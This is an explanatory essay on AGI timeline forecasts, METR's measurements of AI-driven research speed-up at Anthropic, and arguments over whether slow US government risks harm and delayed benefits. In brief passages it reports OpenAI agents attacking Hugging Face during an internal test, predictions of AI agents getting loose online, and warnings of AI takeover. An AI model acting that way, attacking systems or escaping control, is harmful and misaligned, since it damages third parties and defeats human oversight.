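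The other disappointment was that more than two-thirds of the improvement seems to have come from giving models longer to think, which is expensive. A company can go from no thinking time to a minute only once, and there aren't enough chips in the world to go from a minute to a hundred for ordinary questions. The AI 2027 forecasters also realised that their first forecasting model didn't account for improvements getting harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones. Including this made their predicted dates one to two years later. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the expected date for the first general AI system moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025.

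Then opinion reversed within weeks. In early February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a much better coding model on the same day. A Google engineer reported that Claude Code had taken an hour to build a prototype of a system whose design her team had been exploring for a year. In an update that month, Wiblin suspected that both swings had gone too far. He wasn't sure that AI progress itself had sped up, since models might have just become good enough for many people to start using them at work. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) partly answered that question, finding strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of the four measures it studied.

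Opinion on AGI timelines has changed much more than the measurements have. Forecasters were right to lengthen their timelines when reasoning failed to generalise, and to shorten them when agents began to work, but neither event justified a change of several years.

### METR's time horizons

Much of this argument has been about one chart from METR. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the length of task that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate, which it calls the model's time horizon. In its original analysis, METR found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kokotajlo and his colleagues read the same data as showing a doubling every four months from 2024. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year at the first rate and eightfold at the second.

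METR (2026) revised its estimates in January using more tasks, and the recent trend again looked faster than the old one. When Claude Opus 4.6 did very well in February, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that the mood around METR's chart had gone from "feverish to panicked".

The chart has since become less useful because the models have nearly outgrown the tasks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated from other scores that Claude Mythos Preview would have a horizon of about 40 hours, although the longest task in the set takes 30. In May METR said only that the figure was at least 16 hours and that it couldn't reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks. The uncertainty around each estimate has also grown. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, advises policymakers to watch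 the slope of the line rather than whether the latest model is at 12 hours or 16. That is sensible, but the slope is also hard to estimate when the newest point could be almost anywhere above 16 hours.

A 50 per cent success rate is also a low standard for an employee. Todd expected Mythos to manage 40 hours at that rate, but only about six at 80 per cent. METR can also only use tasks that it can score, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks of that kind. A 16-hour horizon in software is therefore weak evidence of whether the same model could spend two days settling a dispute between two departments.

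James Pethokoukis, a self-described pro-abundance writer, was cautious about the Mythos result for a different reason. He thought a new record for working autonomously would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control (Pethokoukis, 2026, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*). Cowen had likewise expected people to take a long time to use o3 well.

### Grading the scenario and moving the dates

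The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has been unusually willing to check its own work. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75 per cent, and in August the project gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them.

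That is an impressive result for a scenario that many readers took as science fiction. The misses were mostly about people and governments. The scenario has China merging its AI companies into a national project in mid-2026, which had not happened. The worst error was the prediction of how much the public would care about AI, though the group suspects it chose a poor survey to test this. American companies were also less secure than the scenario's OpenBrain. These parts of the scenario matter most for government readiness, so its accuracy on benchmarks and revenue only modestly supports them.

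The group also revises its forecasts every few months and uses several milestones. An "automated coder" is AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" meets the same test for the company's whole research staff. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This milestone is the closest to what Klein's callers meant, though it is a higher bar than Buchanan's.

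| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated coder (median) | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder (median) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Before METR's November report | Superhuman AI researcher (median) | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the April change mainly to METR's faster trend and to how much Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August the group preferred a method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method tracks the uplift minus one and assumes this number keeps doubling at a steady rate.

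Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, its doubling time at five months, and the uplift equivalent to an automated coder at 20. The amount by which the uplift exceeds 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, which the group derived from Anthropic's staff surveys after a correction, the date would be around November 2027. If the true uplift in August was only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study that probably underestimated it, the date would be around May 2029. Inputs that informed people could defend therefore give dates 18 months apart.

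The surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of its staff survey in May and concluded that the results were little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo allowed for some of that by choosing a longer doubling time. He was also struck that three methods, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, gave much the same date. But he and his colleagues chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing beliefs.

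### What METR found at Anthropic

The newest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, saw results for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. They think Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

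In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Readers of the public version would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic's speedup was further below two than it was.

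The headline figure depends a good deal on METR's analytical choices. Scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR also warned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported.

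The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that staff who used the best internal model said in informal polls that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. If each researcher did 12 times as much and the company moved only twice as fast, most of the extra work would be lost before it reached the finished model. People still run the research, with AI as an assistant. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion.

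Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported. His reason is fair, but governments still can't see the data and have to rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, since METR took no payment from the company.

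Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 after all. They calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

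METR's report was the biggest single influence on this large change, though the group had other evidence as well. In August even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. They had also judged in August that AI's contribution to research was running well behind the scenario, but three months later they thought it was ahead. Their simpler calculations now give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the versions that fit METR's numbers, but the same model did not predict those numbers. If METR's lower figure of 1.4 is closer to the truth and AI's share is unchanged, the speed-up due to AI is only about 1.3, which on its own would hardly justify moving Lifland's median by three years.

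Other people who take short timelines seriously were more restrained. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a little under 50 per cent odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the baseline. He also thinks it is a clear mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no real chance. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, went further than most and warned that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. By 19 November the change of mood had reached the defence press, in Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

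### Why the charts and the experts disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported in June 2026 that its median expert expects AGI in 2050. It seems odd that such a panel would expect AGI more than 20 years later than other people looking at the same charts.

The wording of the question partly explains the panel's answer. The panel had to assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which its median member thought only 80 per cent likely. Together, the two answers imply about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. AGI also had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the occupation that is hardest for AI. If AI passed that test for programmers and accountants in 2028 but not for diplomats until 2050, AGI would arrive in 2050 by this definition, although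 the economy would have changed long before. METR's chart measures the occupation where AI is strongest, so it will show faster progress than such a forecast even if both are accurate.

Experts also weigh the difference between passing a test and being useful. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by 80,000 Hours, said that models get more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. An AI doesn't learn a job over its first few months as a new employee does. This argument was strong in 2025 but has weakened since. A group of fairly bullish forecasters got AI's test scores for that year about right, but expected the three largest AI start-ups to reach only $16 billion in annualised revenue. The companies reached $30 billion, so customers apparently found the models more useful than even these forecasters had expected.

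The panel also answered in the spring, months before METR's report. Its members may shorten their forecasts when next asked, as Marcus and LeCun have done. A panel's median usually moves slowly, which makes it less sensitive to fashions like those of 2025 but also slower to reflect real changes.

The charts could still mislead in the other direction, because the industry can't expand its inputs at this rate for much longer. Until now it has grown partly by taking chips, electricity and engineers from other uses. By about 2032 it will use so much of the world's supply that little will be left to take, and a single model might cost a trillion dollars to train. Wiblin therefore considers 2028 to 2032 the decisive period. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, he expects progress to be slower.

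Klein's forecast therefore looks better in December 2026 than it did in March 2025, mainly because AI has begun to speed up AI research. He had little evidence that it would when he made the forecast. His earliest deadline, March 2027, will probably pass without AGI in Buchanan's sense, since even the AI Futures Project puts the likely date of a superhuman researcher, a lesser milestone, somewhere in 2027. AGI by March 2028 is a real possibility, and by January 2029 a stronger one. One could defend a 30 per cent chance for Klein's window against both Marcus and Lifland.

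The forecasts also assume that companies will go as fast as they technically can, with nobody deliberately slowing them down, a condition Klein never stated. The AI Futures Project has made its predictions on that basis since August. In September Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow its pace, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. If the companies slow down, January 2029 could pass without AGI even if Klein's callers were right about what they could build.

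## Why slow government is said to be doubly dangerous

The case for a faster government doesn't depend on AGI arriving by January 2029, only on AI changing much faster than the offices that deal with it. On this argument, a slow government fails in two ways, by acting too late to prevent harm and by holding up the benefits. In steps, it goes like this:

1. AI changes within months.
2. Public bodies take years to hire, buy, permit and make rules.
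3. Safeguards therefore arrive after the harm they should have prevented.
4. Benefits wait wherever a public process is the slowest step.
5. A slow government therefore costs more, in harm and in lost benefits, as the technology speeds up.

Neither Klein nor his guests ever stated all five steps together, so the full argument is a reconstruction from what several people have said.

Pahlka (2024) draws the clearest contrast in speed, in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*. She cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that making a rule with public notice and comment takes four years on average. She writes that an AI system will be outdated after four months. At that rate, the technology would go out of date 12 times before the agency finished its rule. Her four-month figure is a round number she did not measure, but the rule would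 still be badly late if the true figure were a year. An article in Lawfare uses METR's doubling times to draw the same contrast between fast technology and slow law.

Klein has said since 2023 that Congress will probably wait until something goes wrong. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, add that officials who start building expertise only when the risks are "unmistakable" will probably be too late for a proportionate response.

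Frazier's imaginary encyclopedia entry about a shortage of computing power illustrates how procedure could delay benefits. In it, Congress sets aside more than $750 billion for chip production in 2029 but requires representatives of five agencies to approve each project unanimously. By 2031, the government has paid out only $50 billion, and a project to forecast severe storms has closed for lack of computing power. Because the entry is fiction, it isn't evidence that this will happen.

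*The AI Adoption Gap*, from the research group Forethought, comes closest to the conclusion. It warns that the federal government is falling behind private firms in using AI. Without investment, it argues, the country will miss the chance for more competent government and also "barrel blindly into danger". Klein made a looser version of the point when he told Buchanan that society was doing no more to prepare for AI's opportunities than for its dangers.

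### Drug trials as a choke point

Klein's main example of a delayed benefit is drug development, which he raised with Buchanan and again with Cowen a few days later. He expects AI to suggest many more promising molecules as it gets better at modelling diseases and the human body. But scientists still have to test each molecule on animals and then on people, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to review the results. Klein told Buchanan that animals and volunteers are very hard to get. He suggested thinking about human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment instead of waiting for them to catch the disease.

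Klein said on Conversations with Tyler that he had seen this bottleneck during COVID. Scientists working on a vaccine against all coronaviruses told him they spent much of their time looking for monkeys to test it on. He wasn't sure whether that was why the vaccine hadn't worked out.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the system can test 100 candidate drugs a year, and AI raises the number arriving from 100 to 300. The backlog grows by 200 a year. After five years, 1,000 candidates are waiting, and a new one at the back of the queue will wait ten years. Researchers are finding three times as many candidates, but patients get no more drugs than before. If AI improves again and 600 arrive each year, every year that officials put off expanding the system adds 500 candidates to the backlog instead of 200, even though the system is no slower than it was.

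Hiring more reviewers would help only if review were the slowest step. If the FDA could review 300 drug candidates but laboratories could get enough monkeys to test only 100, 100 would still get through. Cowen accepted that the FDA might need more staff, though he thought AI could evaluate the drugs. Klein answered that AI will first create "much more of something" that overwhelms a choke point, so officials will have to go through the choke points one by one.

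Hammond said on the Statecraft panel that if AI raised the number of new drugs from 50 a year to 500,000, giving FDA officials AI assistants would not be enough, and the country would need a totally different process that might employ very few people. But if each drug needed 1,000 trial volunteers, 500,000 drugs would need 500 million people a year, more than the population of the United States. Even with a fully automated FDA, an increase on that scale would require a substitute for most human trials.

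Counting all 300 waiting candidates as equally good probably overstates the loss. Klein expects AI to increase both the number of candidate molecules and the share that succeed in trials. If that share rose from 10% to 30%, patients would get three times as many new drugs from the same amount of testing. Companies can also test their most promising candidates first, so those left waiting will tend to be weaker. And some of the delay has nothing to do with government, since a trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes at least five years. Klein's example is good evidence that more discoveries won't automatically mean more medicines, but it doesn't show how much of the shortfall is the government's fault.

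### Klein and Buchanan on the government's pace

Klein rejected the claim that DOGE was preparing the government for AI, but he accepted the complaint behind it. He told Buchanan that he knows pretty well how the federal government works, "and it is too slow" in modernising its technology, working across agencies and making radical changes that would raise productivity.

Buchanan said he "couldn't agree more". He said his White House job existed because President Biden had insisted, in public and in private, that they could not move at "the typical government pace" on AI. He added that he was "not here for stripping it all down".

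They agreed so quickly that neither asked how much faster Buchanan's White House had been, but a case he described elsewhere in the interview suggests an answer. When Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, officials didn't know whether to restrict open-weight models. They asked for public comments and published a report around July 2024, which found no evidence yet that justified restrictions and recommended continued monitoring. Nine months is much faster than four years, although the officials were deciding not to make a rule, which is easier than making one.

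Trump had already repealed the executive order by the time Buchanan spoke to Klein. A president can issue an order quickly because it doesn't need a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it quickly for the same reason. So the White House can move faster than government usually does for a while without making the rest of the government any readier.

### Why Pahlka and Hammond think government adapts slowly

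Pahlka is most concerned with what happens after politicians have acted. The GPS satellites were one case of her cascade of rigidity, and her 2024 essay describes several more. FISMA, the federal information security law, offers about 300 security measures, from which a software team is supposed to choose those that suit its project. Pahlka calls the law fine as written, but in practice the team usually has to carry out all 300. Several layers of managers must approve a launch, most of them can't judge which measures matter, and any of them can refuse. Carrying out every measure can add months or years and takes time away from testing, so the software ends up less secure.

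Hiring goes wrong in a similar way. In 2017 Jack Cable beat 600 other security researchers in a contest to find flaws in the Pentagon's software, then applied for a job there. A personnel officer saw no connection between the programming tools on his CV and the job description, and rejected him. When the team that wanted him intervened, he was told to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and apply again. He got the job only after increasingly senior officials stepped in. Pahlka says many officials believe that letting experts assess applicants in their own field is illegal, which it isn't.

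Pahlka feared that the same thing would happen to Biden's order on AI. It required agencies to consult the public, study the effects on equity, and let people appeal against an AI's decision or opt out. These requirements sounded reasonable to her, but the Postal Service has used a form of AI to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s, and it can't sensibly let people opt out of that. One official responsible for health data had already told researchers they couldn't use "algorithms", which would have ruled out basic mathematical analysis. Someone eventually corrected that mistake. Trump later repealed the order, so nobody will find out whether she was right about the rest of it.

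Many agencies also don't understand their own systems. Pahlka worked with California's unemployment insurance department in 2020 and found that a handful of its 5,000 staff understood individual parts of its computer systems, but nobody understood how the parts fitted together. The department had spent 11 years trying to buy a replacement. An agency in that position has trouble saying what it would use AI for.

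Hammond gives a more political explanation. He told the Statecraft panel that since Richard Nixon's presidency, each party has wanted to restrain the executive in case the other wins it, so the restraints accumulate. Politicians also design programmes to be hard to repeal. His example is WIC, a federal nutrition programme through which, he said, half of American mothers get baby formula. Each state gives one manufacturer an exclusive contract, so every state has someone who will lobby to keep the programme. Hammond blames this arrangement for the severe formula shortage during the pandemic. He said that locking in a programme works while nothing changes, but when technology changes, it delays reform until there is a crisis.

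Hammond's *Ninety-five theses on AI*, the essay Klein mentioned to Buchanan, calls for "firmware-level" reforms to the civil service, procurement, administrative procedure and the structure of agencies. He thinks these would require Congress to pass laws at a rate not seen since Franklin Roosevelt. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), he imagines what happens if Congress doesn't. Life-saving drugs pile up at the FDA, so patients turn to grey markets and to state laws that bypass federal approval. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts. Tax revenue falls as income moves from wages to capital and AI accountants make everyone's finances harder to audit. People who can afford it buy security and schooling from private companies.

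Hammond's scenario ends with engineers ready to switch on a superintelligence and no public body strong enough to stop them. This adds a danger that the five-step argument leaves out, because a government that copes badly with early AI may no longer have the authority it needs when more dangerous systems arrive. Hammond describes the scenario as informed speculation. He guessed that between 2024 and 2027 AI agents would get loose on the internet and infect computers, which partly anticipated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

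Pahlka told the panel that she and Hammond agree much more than they disagree. Both thought Biden's rules would discourage agencies from using AI, and both were dismayed that most states had barely improved their unemployment systems after the pandemic. But Hammond considers the problems worse than Pahlka does, and harder to fix gradually. He said it is often better to build a new system next to a broken one. Pahlka didn't reject that, but warned that it becomes "a very bloody process" if people manage it badly. Hammond can imagine AI doing the work of the civil service, while Pahlka thinks agencies first need product managers who understand a service and are responsible for it, since agencies told to hire 50 AI specialists didn't know what to do with them.

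If Pahlka is right, officials could remove many delays fairly soon, because the law often already allows what they want to do, but if Hammond is right, the largest delays will last until both parties agree to rebuild the system. Pahlka's comparison of two agencies supports her view. The tax service used an internal team to build a free filing tool, and 90 per cent of the users it surveyed rated their experience excellent or above average. The Department of Education relied on traditional contracts for its new student aid form and lost track of 70,000 emails containing parents' proof of income. Both agencies worked under the same Congress, so rules alone can't explain the difference. But the filing tool was only a pilot, and Pahlka agreed that even the pandemic had led to very little reform, which supports Hammond's pessimism. She thought this was partly because reformers had no model of their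 own to offer.

### Railways and nuclear power

In this argument, a good government would deliver safeguards sooner. Vice President Vance had suggested in a speech at a Paris AI summit that countries were being too cautious about the technology. Buchanan disagreed that safety and opportunity are in fundamental tension, and told The Ezra Klein Show that the right amount of safety "unleashes speed". His team had studied the early American railways and discussed them with Biden. Trains crashed often and killed many people, which made others reluctant to travel on them. Air brakes, standard track widths, and block signalling, which keeps two trains off the same stretch of track, followed. These measures weren't always popular, but Buchanan credits them with making the railway system of the late 19th century.

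Klein replied by comparing AI to nuclear power, which also held extraordinary promise. He said most nuclear accidents did not kill many people, but they frightened the public so much that governments regulated the industry heavily. Its advocates, he said, believe the rules "largely strangled" it in its infancy. He wasn't accusing the Biden administration of doing this to AI. He expected AI to go wrong in some ways and "go weird" in others, and wondered which rules would make people comfortable continuing with AI afterwards.

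Both examples can be true. Brakes and signals made railways more attractive because they reduced the danger that kept passengers away. By Klein's account, nuclear rules responded to a fear much larger than the harm and made the technology harder to build. Buchanan accepted that some safety rules stifle a technology. A rule is therefore more likely to speed adoption if it prevents the failures people fear and costs little compared with the trade it brings in. Some AI rules could meet that test, since companies hesitate to hand control to systems they don't trust.

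Neither example fits the five-step argument perfectly. Railway safety measures came after many deaths but still did a lot of good, so late safeguards can help. Nuclear power suggests another danger of delay, since a frightened public may demand stricter rules than it would have accepted earlier. Modest early safeguards could therefore protect the later benefits. Klein has long favoured something similar, telling 80,000 Hours in 2023 that government should slow AI down by "forcing it to be better".

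Early rules can also be bad, and slow lawmaking delays those too. Dean Ball accepted in early 2024 that AGI was probably close and that government was weak. In *AGI, Political Unrest, and How to Deal with It*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he concluded that onerous AI rules would be hard to enforce and could make the government even less competent and legitimate. He supported a few measures, including reporting requirements for large training runs, but wanted officials to concentrate on basic duties such as public safety, sound budgets and reliable energy. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Ninety-five theses on AI*, Hammond likewise calls it unwise to write comprehensive laws while the technology they regulate is still changing. If Congress had passed a detailed law about chatbots in 2023, it might fit the agents of 2026 badly.

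Winter and Bullock avoid much of this problem by proposing that governments build expertise and institutions now but hold off on heavy rules until they know more. Even some people who distrust regulation want part of this. *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One*, a reply to Hammond, is sceptical of most regulation of anything but calls the case for overseeing the leading AI labs "overwhelming".

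Slow lawmakers can sometimes act early, as the European Union did with its AI Act. Klein and Buchanan had joked about Europe's "slow-moving bureaucracies", which were still working out the act's details. But after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company told the EU's AI Office as well as the public, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Some assessments suggest that American state laws may be poorly equipped for similar events. A duty to report serious incidents can survive many changes in technology because it doesn't depend on a particular kind of model. But it is a limited safeguard. The AI Office learned of the attack after it had happened, and LawAI's full title adds "if we're lucky" to the claim that the act requires such reports.

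### Procedures that protect people

Klein is most troubled by the objection that procedure also protects people, which he calls "the question of voice". Over several decades, Americans have gained many ways to object to a project, such as speaking at planning meetings or suing under state and federal environmental laws. Klein and Thompson cite research in their book that finds this is a key reason building has become so expensive. But Klein wants people to be able to say that a project will harm them, and he doesn't want a government that can ignore them.

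Klein told Conversations with Tyler that China built 23,000 miles of high-speed railway while California was failing to build 500. Chinese officials can move a storage facility that is in the way, whereas California can spend years in court over moving one a few feet. He said the Chinese approach produces trains but also lets the government abuse people's rights. He saw a dark version of his own agenda in DOGE, which was acting with very little public input.

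Comment periods for federal rules, like planning meetings, draw an unrepresentative public. They favour lobbyists and organised groups, who know how the process works. Removing such a procedure may silence fewer ordinary citizens than its defenders fear, but a resident with a real complaint would still lose a way to raise it. Klein has no formula for weighing that loss against the gains.

The same difficulty applies to AI in government. A right to appeal would be absurd when a machine reads the address on an envelope, but it matters a great deal to someone wrongly refused unemployment benefit by a machine. Pahlka accepts that government needs constraints on its use of AI, but she complains that cautious officials apply them rigidly, whatever the stakes.

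Faster technology can also make a safeguard more valuable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agency decides 10,000 benefit claims a month and gets 2 per cent wrong, or 200. If AI lets it decide 100,000 claims with the same error rate, it gets 2,000 wrong. The faster agency helps more people and needs a better appeals process. So the last step of the argument is incomplete, because speed can increase the harm from removing a safeguard as well as the harm from the delay it causes.

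Some public work is also hard to value because its benefits are rarely visible. Klein told Cowen that the government manages many risks that would cause no trouble in most years even if nobody watched them, but that one of them eventually causes trouble. An office can look like a choke point for a decade and then prevent a disaster. This doesn't settle whether to cut such offices, but it gives reformers a reason to find out what a procedure is for before they remove it.

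### Whether slow adoption gives government time

If people take decades to adopt AI, as they did with electricity, a rule that takes four years to write could still arrive in time. Klein and Buchanan both expected some firms and industries to adopt AI well before others. That would give officials a chance to learn from the first ones affected.

Hammond expects less time. His Foundation for American Innovation essay gives ride-sharing as a small example of technology replacing a public system. In New York City, he writes, taxis fell from about 90 per cent of trips to about 10 per cent in five years, and much of the market moved from a public commission's rules to those of private platforms. The average federal rule takes four years to complete, only one year less than that shift took. Hammond also expects AI to become much easier to install between 2028 and 2031, once general systems can watch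 employees and learn to copy their work. That forecast is speculative, but AI would have to become easier to install to spread faster than electricity did.

Slow adoption helps much less with harms that need only one user. A new drug has to pass through laboratories, clinics and regulators before it helps anyone, but a hacker can use a new model on the day it becomes available. OpenAI was still running the agents that attacked Hugging Face in an internal test, and they hadn't reached customers in that form. Officials may therefore have years to prepare for changes in office work but almost no time to prepare for a cyberattack. In the drug example, slow public procedures cause some of the delay, so the extra time to prepare also means that patients wait longer for treatment.

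The argument that safeguards will come too late is strongest for security. Fields such as medicine, where the state controls some of the steps, are where the argument about delayed benefits is strongest. For jobs, a lot depends on how quickly firms change.

### What a faster state might do

A government that moved faster could still use AI badly. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) borrow the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies live in a "narrow corridor" between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. They argue that AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, toward a "despotic Leviathan" that uses AI for surveillance and control or an "absent Leviathan" that loses its legitimacy to private groups with powerful AI. Faster government would help with the second danger but could make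 the first worse.

Much depends on whether people or machines do the additional work. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out that human officials may resist a leader who abuses power because they fear prosecution, care about their reputation after they leave office, or have a crisis of conscience. An AI system built to obey would have none of these reasons to resist, and one system could eventually do the work of an entire bureaucracy. In some cases, the abundance writers would probably want to keep the delays caused by human reluctance, even though they look the same as ordinary slowness from outside.

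This objection applies less to Pahlka's reforms than to Hammond's vision of AI replacing the civil service. Letting a security expert choose which of 300 measures to use gives more discretion to an official who can still refuse an illegal order. The objection hardly applies to finding more laboratory animals. People who want a faster government therefore need to say which part they would speed up and who could still stop it.

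Operation Warp Speed is the abundance writers' best evidence that a fast American government can act well. Klein told Cowen that the government sped up the vaccine and gave it to everyone for free. But the officials had one goal that nearly everyone shared, and they could track their progress by counting doses. The three AI goals that policymakers have described to Klein can conflict. If officials speed up before choosing among them, they will probably make the most progress on beating China, which is already their top priority.

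## Should government be cut back to make way for AI?

Tyler Cowen has suggested that if public offices are slow and AI will soon be able to do much of their work, perhaps the government should start laying off office workers now. He raised the idea with Klein on 7 March 2025, when they recorded their interview for Conversations with Tyler. Cowen asked what the federal government should do to prepare for AGI, then suggested, "We should just lay off people, right?" Klein laughed and said he wouldn't put it that way. Cowen said he meant layoffs as a first step, then allowed that they might be the second or third, but he still thought they should come early.

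The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's drive to cut federal staff and programmes, had been at work for several weeks under Elon Musk, and the government was already laying people off. So Cowen and Klein were also arguing about whether there was a good reason for DOGE's cuts, even if it wasn't DOGE's own.

### Cowen's case for early layoffs

Cowen based his argument on how much companies can now do with very few people. He said Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator, had eight people at the peak of its innovation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says one person will be able to run a billion-dollar company. Cowen suspected it would take two or three, but thought such companies were not far off. He concluded that in significant parts of the government, though "by no means all", more or less the same people could stay at the top, directing AI systems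 and far fewer staff.

Klein expected AI to send the drug regulators more work. Cowen said he would move people there from other offices, and he objected to the assumption that total staffing must always grow. Klein replied that the civilian federal workforce has stayed at about two million since roughly the 1950s. Cowen brought up consultants, whom that figure excludes, and Klein said he would bring much of the outside work back into government.

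The other half of Cowen's case doesn't depend on AI. He cited the political scientist Steven Teles's work on "kludgeocracy". A kludge is a clumsy fix that people add to a system instead of redesigning it, and Cowen said the federal government had accumulated at least 50 years of them. He said everyone in government knew this and several administrations had tried to deal with it. Al Gore "did a bit" as vice president without really stopping it. Cowen therefore thought the only remedy was a good deal of disruption, which would hurt at first. He said later administrations could rehire the people they needed and sort out the rest over 8 to 12 years, with help from AI.

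He compared this to the New Deal agencies, which began without experience, data or enough staff and improved over time. They are good evidence that a weak agency can learn, but most were new, so a clumsy start left people little worse off than before. Cutting an agency that people already rely on harms them while its successors are learning.

### Klein wants to know what the AI is for

Klein laughed at this, but he agreed with some of it. He called the civil service rules archaic and said they make it much too hard to hire people, fire them or reorganise an agency. But he wanted managers to use some judgement when making such changes. DOGE had fired probationary employees, who he said were disproportionately young or recently promoted. Cowen wasn't sure this was happening, but Klein knew people who had lost their jobs that way. Some of the people DOGE was dismissing had taken a long time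 to recruit, because agencies needed exemptions to pay them more.

His main objection was that nobody had decided what the AI would do. He asked what its "value function" was, meaning the goal it would try to achieve, and what prompt anyone had given it. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals people intend. They have mostly discussed it in connection with superintelligence, but Klein said it is also a constant problem with near-term systems. Until officials choose a goal, they can't know which jobs the AI will make unnecessary.

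Klein's main example of work that AI would increase was drug trials, and energy was another. If AI discovers better materials for solar panels or better ways to use geothermal heat, some parts of the Department of Energy may matter less, while the offices that issue permits will matter more. He thought that, at least at first, the government would need the ability to move people around more than it would need a smaller staff.

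He also objected that DOGE was "breaking things right now that AI's not about to fix". He knew people at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau who had been getting money back for victims of scams, and he expected AI to make scamming much easier. He wanted to see the AI working before anyone lost a job to make room for it. Otherwise the government would be firing people in the hope that Altman's idea of a tiny company would work at the Social Security Administration in 2027.

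### A foreign aid agency with 350 people

Cowen's test case was USAID, the American foreign aid agency, which DOGE had already gutted. He said large charitable foundations are, on average, no better run than small ones. He imagined that in five years USAID might give away more money, and do it more effectively, with about 350 employees plus AGI. It would also rely far less on American contractors, whose share of the work he regarded as corporate welfare. He asked Klein why that wasn't a good vision.

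Klein said he could imagine supporting it. The AGI would do roughly what the charity evaluator GiveWell does, working out where each dollar does the most good. But people would still have to give vaccines and hand out HIV drugs. A smaller office in Washington might therefore mean more staff elsewhere, which Klein said he would accept.

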